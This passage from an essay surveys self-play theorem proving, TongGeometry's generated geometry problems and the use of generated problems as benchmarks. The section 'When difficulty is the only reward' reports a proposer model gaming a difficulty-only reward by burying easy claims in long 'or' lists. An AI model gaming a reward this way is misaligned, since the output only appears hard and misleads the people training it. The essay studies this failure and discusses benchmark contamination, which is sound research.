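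Rute (2024), in a Lean forum post, relays examples from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. A variant might restrict a statement to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. For example, one statement might be that n³ + 5n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The variant for multiples of 6 is obvious. The variant for even n requires proving only divisibility by 3, and a prover that learns to write n³ + 5n as (n − 1)n(n + 1) + 6n can use the same step in the general proof.

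Lean checks every attempt, so the reward for a variant is as reliable as the reward for the original. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the contest's hardest, after several days of computation. The whole system produced that score, so it doesn't show how much the variants contributed.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, offer a more direct test on a smaller scale. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 3,323 problems in Lean. In each round, a conjecturer writes a simpler relative of every problem that the solver hasn't yet solved, and the solver makes eight attempts at each original and each relative. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the conjecturer's problems for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is

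R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but it drops to zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of that round. One success in eight attempts therefore gives 7/8, and four give 1/2. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate, though. If the true rate on a problem is 5%, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time, and a useful problem will get a score of zero.

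This method would eventually solve 7% more of the problems than reinforcement learning on the originals alone, according to a curve fitted to the results. It also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that the simpler method never solved. It solved more problems in total than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison was uneven. The larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had been training on the same problems for 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 per problem.

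Bailey and colleagues also ran a version in which the conjecturer never learns. They say AlphaProof works this way, with a fixed Gemini model writing its variants. In their experiment, the practice problems still helped, but less than when the conjecturer learned too, because the solver soon learned to solve everything the fixed conjecturer tended to write, which left fewer useful problems.

TongGeometry's collection is far larger but has the same limit in principle, because training doesn't add to its small number of long problems. But researchers can remove duplicates from a fixed collection and check its quality before training, and they can reuse it for another model. Its quality also can't decline during training, as sometimes happens with problems from an adaptive proposer.

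### When difficulty is the only reward

Rewarding a proposer more for harder problems encourages it to make them hard in any way it can. Bailey and colleagues showed this by removing the guide, so that the reward depended only on the solver's success rate. Late in training, more than 80% of the conjecturer's problems ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

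Such problems are hard in an unhelpful way. To prove "P or Q or R", it is enough to prove one of the three, so a conjecturer can make a problem hard by placing an easy claim in a long list that the solver has to search. In one example, the original theorem needed a proof by cases, according to which side of a triangle was longest. The guided conjecturer produced one of those cases by fixing the order of the sides, while the unguided one produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

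The unguided conjecturer produced more problems that the solver could learn from, yet the solver solved fewer of the original problems. The fitted ceilings were 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. That 1.6-point difference is small, and Bailey and colleagues warn against relying on differences below 1.1 points. In this experiment, giving the conjecturer an unsolved problem to work from mattered much more than giving it a guide. When it had neither, its practice problems were no better for the solver than having none.

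Bailey and colleagues set the guide's standards during a long trial run by reading the generated problems, noting what was wrong with them, and rewriting the guide's instructions. The final instructions favour a simple conclusion and no redundant premises, so the guide would presumably have marked down TongGeometry's Beijing problem for its unnecessary parallel line.

TongGeometry's generator has no reward to exploit, so it can't drift towards obscure problems in this way. The risk arises only if someone ranks its output by proof trace length alone.

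Another possible criterion is how useful a theorem is in later proofs, regardless of how hard it was to prove. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and picking out theorems that look useful, which it then uses as lemmas in later searches. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems this way, along with proofs of some human-written problems. The theorems also helped a language model prove more.

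### Losing variety

A proposer can also keep returning to the same few ideas. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) gives a way to picture this. It treats theorems as points in a network and links two of them only if every prover in some class succeeds about equally often on both. If succ(x, f) is the success rate of prover f on theorem x, a link between x and y requires

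|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε

for every f, where ε is a small number. A simple conjecturer moves at random from one theorem to a linked one.

A walk on a finite, connected network of theorems that chooses evenly among the links at each step visits each theorem in proportion to its number of links. Suppose one family has 1,000 variants, all linked to each other, and another has ten. The large family has 100 times as many theorems, and each has 999 links rather than nine, so it gets 11,100 times as many visits, ignoring the few links between families. Geometry has many families of variants, such as the restatements of a single collinearity.

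*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, a system for optimisation problems. It keeps a problem only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and it removes duplicates by comparing each new problem's signature with those already stored. The solver then trains on a mixture of 80% new problems and 20% old ones. The overlap filter on TongGeometry's replay buffer serves much the same purpose as OPT-Zero's duplicate check.

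The solver can lose variety too. With one common training method, Bailey and colleagues' solver made nearly the same attempt at a problem every time, so it solved most problems either always or never. The conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning, and the practice problems added almost nothing to the final result. A different training rule prevented this by keeping the solver's attempts varied.

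### What a checker catches

A symbolic checker, such as Lean or a geometry engine, is most useful for rejecting wrong answers. Without one, a system might accept whichever answer its model gives most often, and training would then reinforce any mistake the model repeats in most of its attempts. Running code on a few test cases is better, but a faulty program can still pass them all. *Propose, Solve, Verify* calls rewards based on such tests "brittle and prone to error propagation" and replaces them with formal proofs that the code is correct.

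Practising on machine-made problems can help even when there is no reliable way to check the answers. *Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* compares ways to use extra computation on hard programming problems. Its method, in which a model practises on tasks it generates, did best whether the checker was strong or weak, and its lead grew as the checker got weaker.

Even a perfect checker only confirms that a proof matches a formal statement, and that statement may be wrong. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that a machine had translated into Lean, and used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to discard those that a translation error had made impossible. This left 3,323, so about a third were apparently faulty. TongGeometry's generated problems avoid translation errors because they start out in the program's own language.

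Developers can also use a checker to remove trivial problems by having it try an easy proof first. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files and discarded any that Lean's automatic proof command, aesop, could prove. Of the conjectures generated, 3,776 (31%) were valid Lean that aesop could not prove. Like TongGeometry's test for auxiliaries, this filter only identifies problems that are trivial for one particular program.

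A checker doesn't filter out obscure or repetitive problems. The long lists of alternatives in Bailey and colleagues' experiment included many true theorems with proofs that Lean had verified. Developers have to address these faults in other ways, such as giving the system an unsolved target, limiting near-copies, or adding a judge of quality.

### Whether others can use TongGeometry's problems

With the data, outsiders could find out how common these faults are in TongGeometry's collection, but no public release of its code, models or generated problems has turned up. The journal article's pages on BIGAI's website and Yixin Zhu's site don't link to any of them. The preprint's closing notes cover funding, author contributions and competing interests, but not code or data. In a survey of geometry datasets in December 2025, before the journal article came out, Duan and colleagues complained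 that TongGeometry's "further technical details are not provided".

No published work has turned up in which people outside the team trained a model on TongGeometry's problems. The closest case is Seed-Geometry, whose developers say they built on TongGeometry's success. Zhao and colleagues report that its training set has 230 million examples. Seed-Geometry shows that the approach is spreading, but it is not an independent test of TongGeometry's 6.69 billion problems.

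Open code makes such reuse much easier. Zhao and colleagues built InternGeometry's engine on two open-source engines, AlphaGeometry's and a replacement for it called Newclid. They added features those engines lacked, including Menelaus' theorem and a way to adjust several points at once to meet a shared condition. With the code for TongGeometry's generator, another team could make similar additions, or connect the generator to a solver and use the solver's failures to choose which figures to draw next. Even a random sample of a few thousand of TongGeometry's problems would let outsiders measure how many are near-copies and how many are trivial for a stronger engine.

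## Whether machine-made problems can test mathematical AI

Problems that developers haven't released for training could still make a good test of mathematical AI. The field needs new tests because old ones quickly stop being useful. This happens when models have already seen the problems (contamination) or when the best models all reach the top score (saturation).

### How fixed tests wear out

Contamination usually happens by accident. Someone puts a test online, other people post solutions, and developers collect it all, along with billions of other pages, to train their next model. The model can then score well by remembering answers. To measure the effect, researchers write a second test of equal difficulty and compare the scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a group did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set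 of school word problems. On the new set, GSM1k, the accuracy of some families of models fell by up to 13%. In 2025 another group made a similar replacement for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found clear signs that MMLU's questions had leaked too.

Rewording old problems is easier than writing new ones, but *Agent Island* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing or translating a test doesn't prevent contamination. In geometry, a reworded problem can keep the same proof. The Beijing organisers swapped two corners of the triangle in TongGeometry's problem and relettered the rest, and the submitted proof still works once its letters are changed to match.

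Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead created FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even Fields medallists find hard. The problems were unpublished, although *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that any fixed set may leak into training data over time. FrontierMath saturated quickly, with the score rising from 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model, to 40.7% at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. A score of 94% leaves about 18 of the 300 problems to separate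 the best models, and a few faulty ones among them could change the ranking.

Scores on tests of formal proof have also risen sharply. In 2025, STP proved only eight of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) lists a later system, Aleph Prover, as solving 668 of 672.

The IMO avoids most contamination by setting new problems every year, but AI systems can now get full marks on it too. At the July 2026 contest, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and Xiaohongshu said that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model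 is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, as the lightest of a family of three. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 for each.

Six problems are too few to rank strong models precisely. A model with a 0.61 chance of solving each problem like these would still solve all six about one time in 20, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a model nearly always solves such problems or was lucky.

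The contest still separates weaker models from stronger ones. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 problems, which were released after the models' training data ended. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest, while none of the 18 runs by models below the frontier solved problem 3. The software around a model also made a large difference. GLM 5.2, an open model, averaged 20.7 points in its provider's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to earn a higher medal.

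Harder tests help for a while. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, *Nature*, 12 June 2026) reported that the best model had scored six out of ten on First Proof, a set of problems the models hadn't seen. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so the June score is already out of date. Replacing a test also makes progress harder to track, because 60% on a hard new test can't be compared with 94% on an old one.

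### What a generator could offer

A generator could make the exam after developers finish training the model. Since no collection of TongGeometry's problems is public, developers are unlikely to have trained a model on them. Every problem comes with a proof, so the examiner knows it has a solution.

The number of problems matters more than it might seem. If a solver's true success rate is p, a test of n independent problems estimates it to within about

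1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side, 95 times out of 100. For a success rate near 30%, getting within five percentage points takes about 320 problems. The IMO would need more than 50 years to set that many, even counting all its subjects together.

The problems have to be independent, and goals from the same configuration aren't, because they share the same hidden points. An exam of 320 problems from four configurations would be closer to an exam of four problems. The examiner should therefore take one goal from each configuration and discard any configuration that differs from another only by a spare point.

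Proof trace length would give the examiner a rough control over difficulty. The exam could have equal numbers of problems with traces of about 100, 200, 400 and 800 links. When the best models solve nearly everything up to 400, the examiner can add a group at 1,600 and keep the older groups for comparison. A new fixed test usually lacks this continuity with the one it replaces. The examiner would still have to measure whether problems with longer traces are harder for a language model.

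### Three problems out of ten

AlphaGeometry has the only published score on problems that TongGeometry generated. Zhang and colleagues say in the preprint that AlphaGeometry solved three of the ten they sent to competitions, though the main text doesn't identify the three.

The ten problems may have been no harder for AlphaGeometry than ordinary olympiad problems. It solved only 45% of the broader MO-TG-225, and a solver with that success rate would solve three or fewer out of ten about 26% of the time. The result looks poor next to AlphaGeometry's 25 out of 30 on IMO-AG-30, but that set suits its language. If the ten had been as easy for it as IMO-AG-30, the chance of solving three or fewer would be well under 1%.

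Taken alone, three out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%, and this assumes a random sample, which the ten problems were not. One of them, the fifth USEMO problem, is a question about how two lines must be related. AlphaGeometry proves statements, so someone would have to work out the answer before the program could start. The result shows little more than that the ten problems weren't all trivial for a strong solver of early 2024.

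TongGeometry's own score on the ten problems would not be informative, because the system recorded a proof of each one when it found the problem. A fair comparison needs problems from a third source, or at least solvers that had no part in making the test.

There appears to be no published test of current general-purpose models on TongGeometry's generated problems. The two general-purpose models in the 2024 tests attempted only problems written by people, and both are long out of date. Anyone could give the ten printed problems to a current model, but they have been online since December 2024, so the model may have been trained on them.

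### What a score would measure

Even a large, secret set of TongGeometry's problems would test only part of olympiad geometry and none of the other three olympiad subjects. The problems can include only facts that the system's language can record, which excludes inequalities and loci. Geometry may also be a poor place to look for the weaknesses of current models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that at the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's Nemotron system got full marks on problem 2, a triangle geometry problem, but one point each on problems 3 and 6.

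The rules that generate the problems also affect which systems can solve them. If the examiner discards every fact that TongGeometry's rules can prove from the given figure alone, a solver with only those rules must score zero, while an engine of similar strength with different rules might solve many. Adding TongGeometry's language models probably reverses this bias, because they were trained on problems from the same search and each problem has at least one solution made of steps in the system's own language.

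A solver that uses algebra could avoid the hidden points. TongGeometry's ten kinds of fact translate into equations between coordinates, which Wu's method handles well. A general model that can run code might assign coordinates to the triangle, expand some polynomials and reach a correct proof without the ingenuity the problem was meant to require. This approach is legitimate, and contestants use it by hand. But a high score could then reflect a good algebra program, so the examiner has to decide in advance whether to allow one.

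Memorization is also a problem, because a newly generated statement can be an old theorem. For example, a model trained on an olympiad textbook may have memorized the lemma about the nine-point centre and cite it instead of proving it. Keeping the generated file secret does not prevent this kind of contamination.

The measure of difficulty is also the length of one system's proof. A model that reasons in ordinary language and knows inversion or trigonometry might need only half a page to prove what takes that system 800 steps.

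### Tests that already use generated problems

The nearest relative of a TongGeometry exam comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGeoGen*, who built an engine that generates geometry problems with diagrams, checked proofs and explanations in ordinary language. The engine starts from one of 46 basic scenes, adds constructions at random and applies its rules until nothing new follows. It keeps a problem only if

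|P| ≥ τ₁ and |S_P| / |S₀| ≥ τ₂,

where |P| is the number of steps in the proof, S₀ is the set of statements given with the figure, S_P is the set of those that the proof uses, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. The first condition is much like a minimum trace length. The second removes problems with too many idle premises, such as the parallel line in the Beijing problem.

Fu and colleagues produced 200,000 problems and offer 2,342 of them as a training set and 240 as a test set. Both sets came from the same rules and scenes, so a model that improves on the test set after training may only have learned patterns specific to the engine. They therefore also tested their trained models on three sets from other sources, including OlympiadBench, and found substantial improvements on those too. An exam made of TongGeometry problems would need the same kind of check against outside problems.

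*MathDuels* (2026) has models write problems for each other instead of using an engine. Each of 19 frontier models writes 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics, so 95 of the 570 problems are in geometry and topology. Eleven of the 570 were invalid. Each of the other 559 went to the 18 models that hadn't written it, for 10,062 attempts in total. *MathDuels* rates models on both writing and solving, and each new model adds its own problems, so the test can get harder as models improve.

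Since 98% of the problems are valid, language models evidently no longer need a geometry engine to write problems that have an answer. But a program marks the attempts by comparing final expressions, so a lucky or badly argued solution gets the same score as a sound one. The design can also reward a model for writing problems that are merely obscure. Bailey and colleagues found this fault when they rewarded a proposer only for difficulty.

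*EternalMath* (2026) varies its problems by changing numbers. It takes computable results from new research papers, replaces specific values with parameters, and runs code to find the answer for each new choice of values. If a paper gives a formula for counting objects of size n, one exam could use n = 17 and the next n = 23. TongGeometry can't refresh a problem this way. Its theorems hold for every triangle, so moving the corners gives the same theorem and proof.

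*Ask-E* (2026) offers an alternative to proof length. It sets the difficulty of a machine-written question with two solvers, one at each end of the target range. The question is too easy if both answer correctly, too hard if both fail, and suitable if exactly one succeeds. If the solvers succeed independently with probabilities p and q, a question passes with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If a weak solver succeeds on 20% of problems and a strong one on 90%, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one of them solves a given problem is 0.74. For two equally good solvers, the chance is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. This is the quantity that guides training on problems near a model's limit. An examiner could make a rough first selection of TongGeometry's problems by trace length, then apply the same test. Difficulty would then be relative to the two chosen solvers, and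 the examiner would have to replace them as models improved.

### What a sound test would need

Human contestants would give the scale a reference point that doesn't change with each new model. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium beat the average team but fell short of all the teams' combined score. Whether the model had passed human level therefore depended on which human score it was compared with, and the organisers of a TongGeometry exam would have to choose one before anyone saw the results.

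A common method for putting people and problems on one scale is the Rasch model. It gives each solver an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct solution at

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

Suppose students with ability 0 solve a generated problem 25% of the time. Its difficulty is then ln 3, or about 1.1, and a solver with ability 2 should solve it about 71% of the time. If students attempt some generated problems alongside past olympiad problems of known difficulty, the examiner can place both kinds on the same scale and see how well trace length predicts difficulty. The same past problems could also link successive exams. *Agent Island* cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as a way to compare models that took different tests.

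The Rasch model assumes that if one problem is harder than another for one solver, it is harder for every solver. This may not hold across students, rule engines and language models. The examiner could check this by fitting the scale to each group separately. The first human data may already exist, because the Beijing organisers had to mark contestants' answers to TongGeometry's exam problem.

The test also needs a search for known equivalents, which is difficult. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, turned out to be a problem from China's 2012 IMO team selection test. If specialists can overlook a contest problem on a list of research questions, anyone making a geometry exam from several hundred generated statements should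 expect to miss a few known lemmas.

Examiners can keep some of the known results they find and use them for comparison. They could compare a model's scores on known problems with its scores on apparently new ones of similar difficulty, much as researchers compared GSM8K with GSM1k. If the model does far better on the known problems, it is probably relying on memory, while equal scores give examiners some reason to trust the rest of the exam.

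Finally, someone has to grade the proofs. TongGeometry's engine can check a proof in its own language, but general models write proofs in prose, which automatic graders tend to score generously. Nemotron's two internal verifiers gave its 2026 IMO solutions about 32 points, while the official graders gave them 30, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The grading standard matters as much as the grader. AutoFyn's developers award seven points for a complete proof and zero for anything less. A second model audits each solution, and three past IMO medallists review the audits. Under that rule, Nemotron would lose the single points it earned on two problems and finish with 28, one below the cutoff.

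Formal proof helps only if it covers the whole argument. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that writes a solution in ordinary language and a matching proof in Lean. On the IMO problems, a final judge compares the two and rejects the solution if it contains a step missing from the Lean proof. A former IMO medallist also marked the solutions independently.

Such graders could use TongGeometry's stored proof as a reference solution but not as an answer key, because a correct proof that used a different extra point, or coordinates and no extra point, would also deserve full marks.
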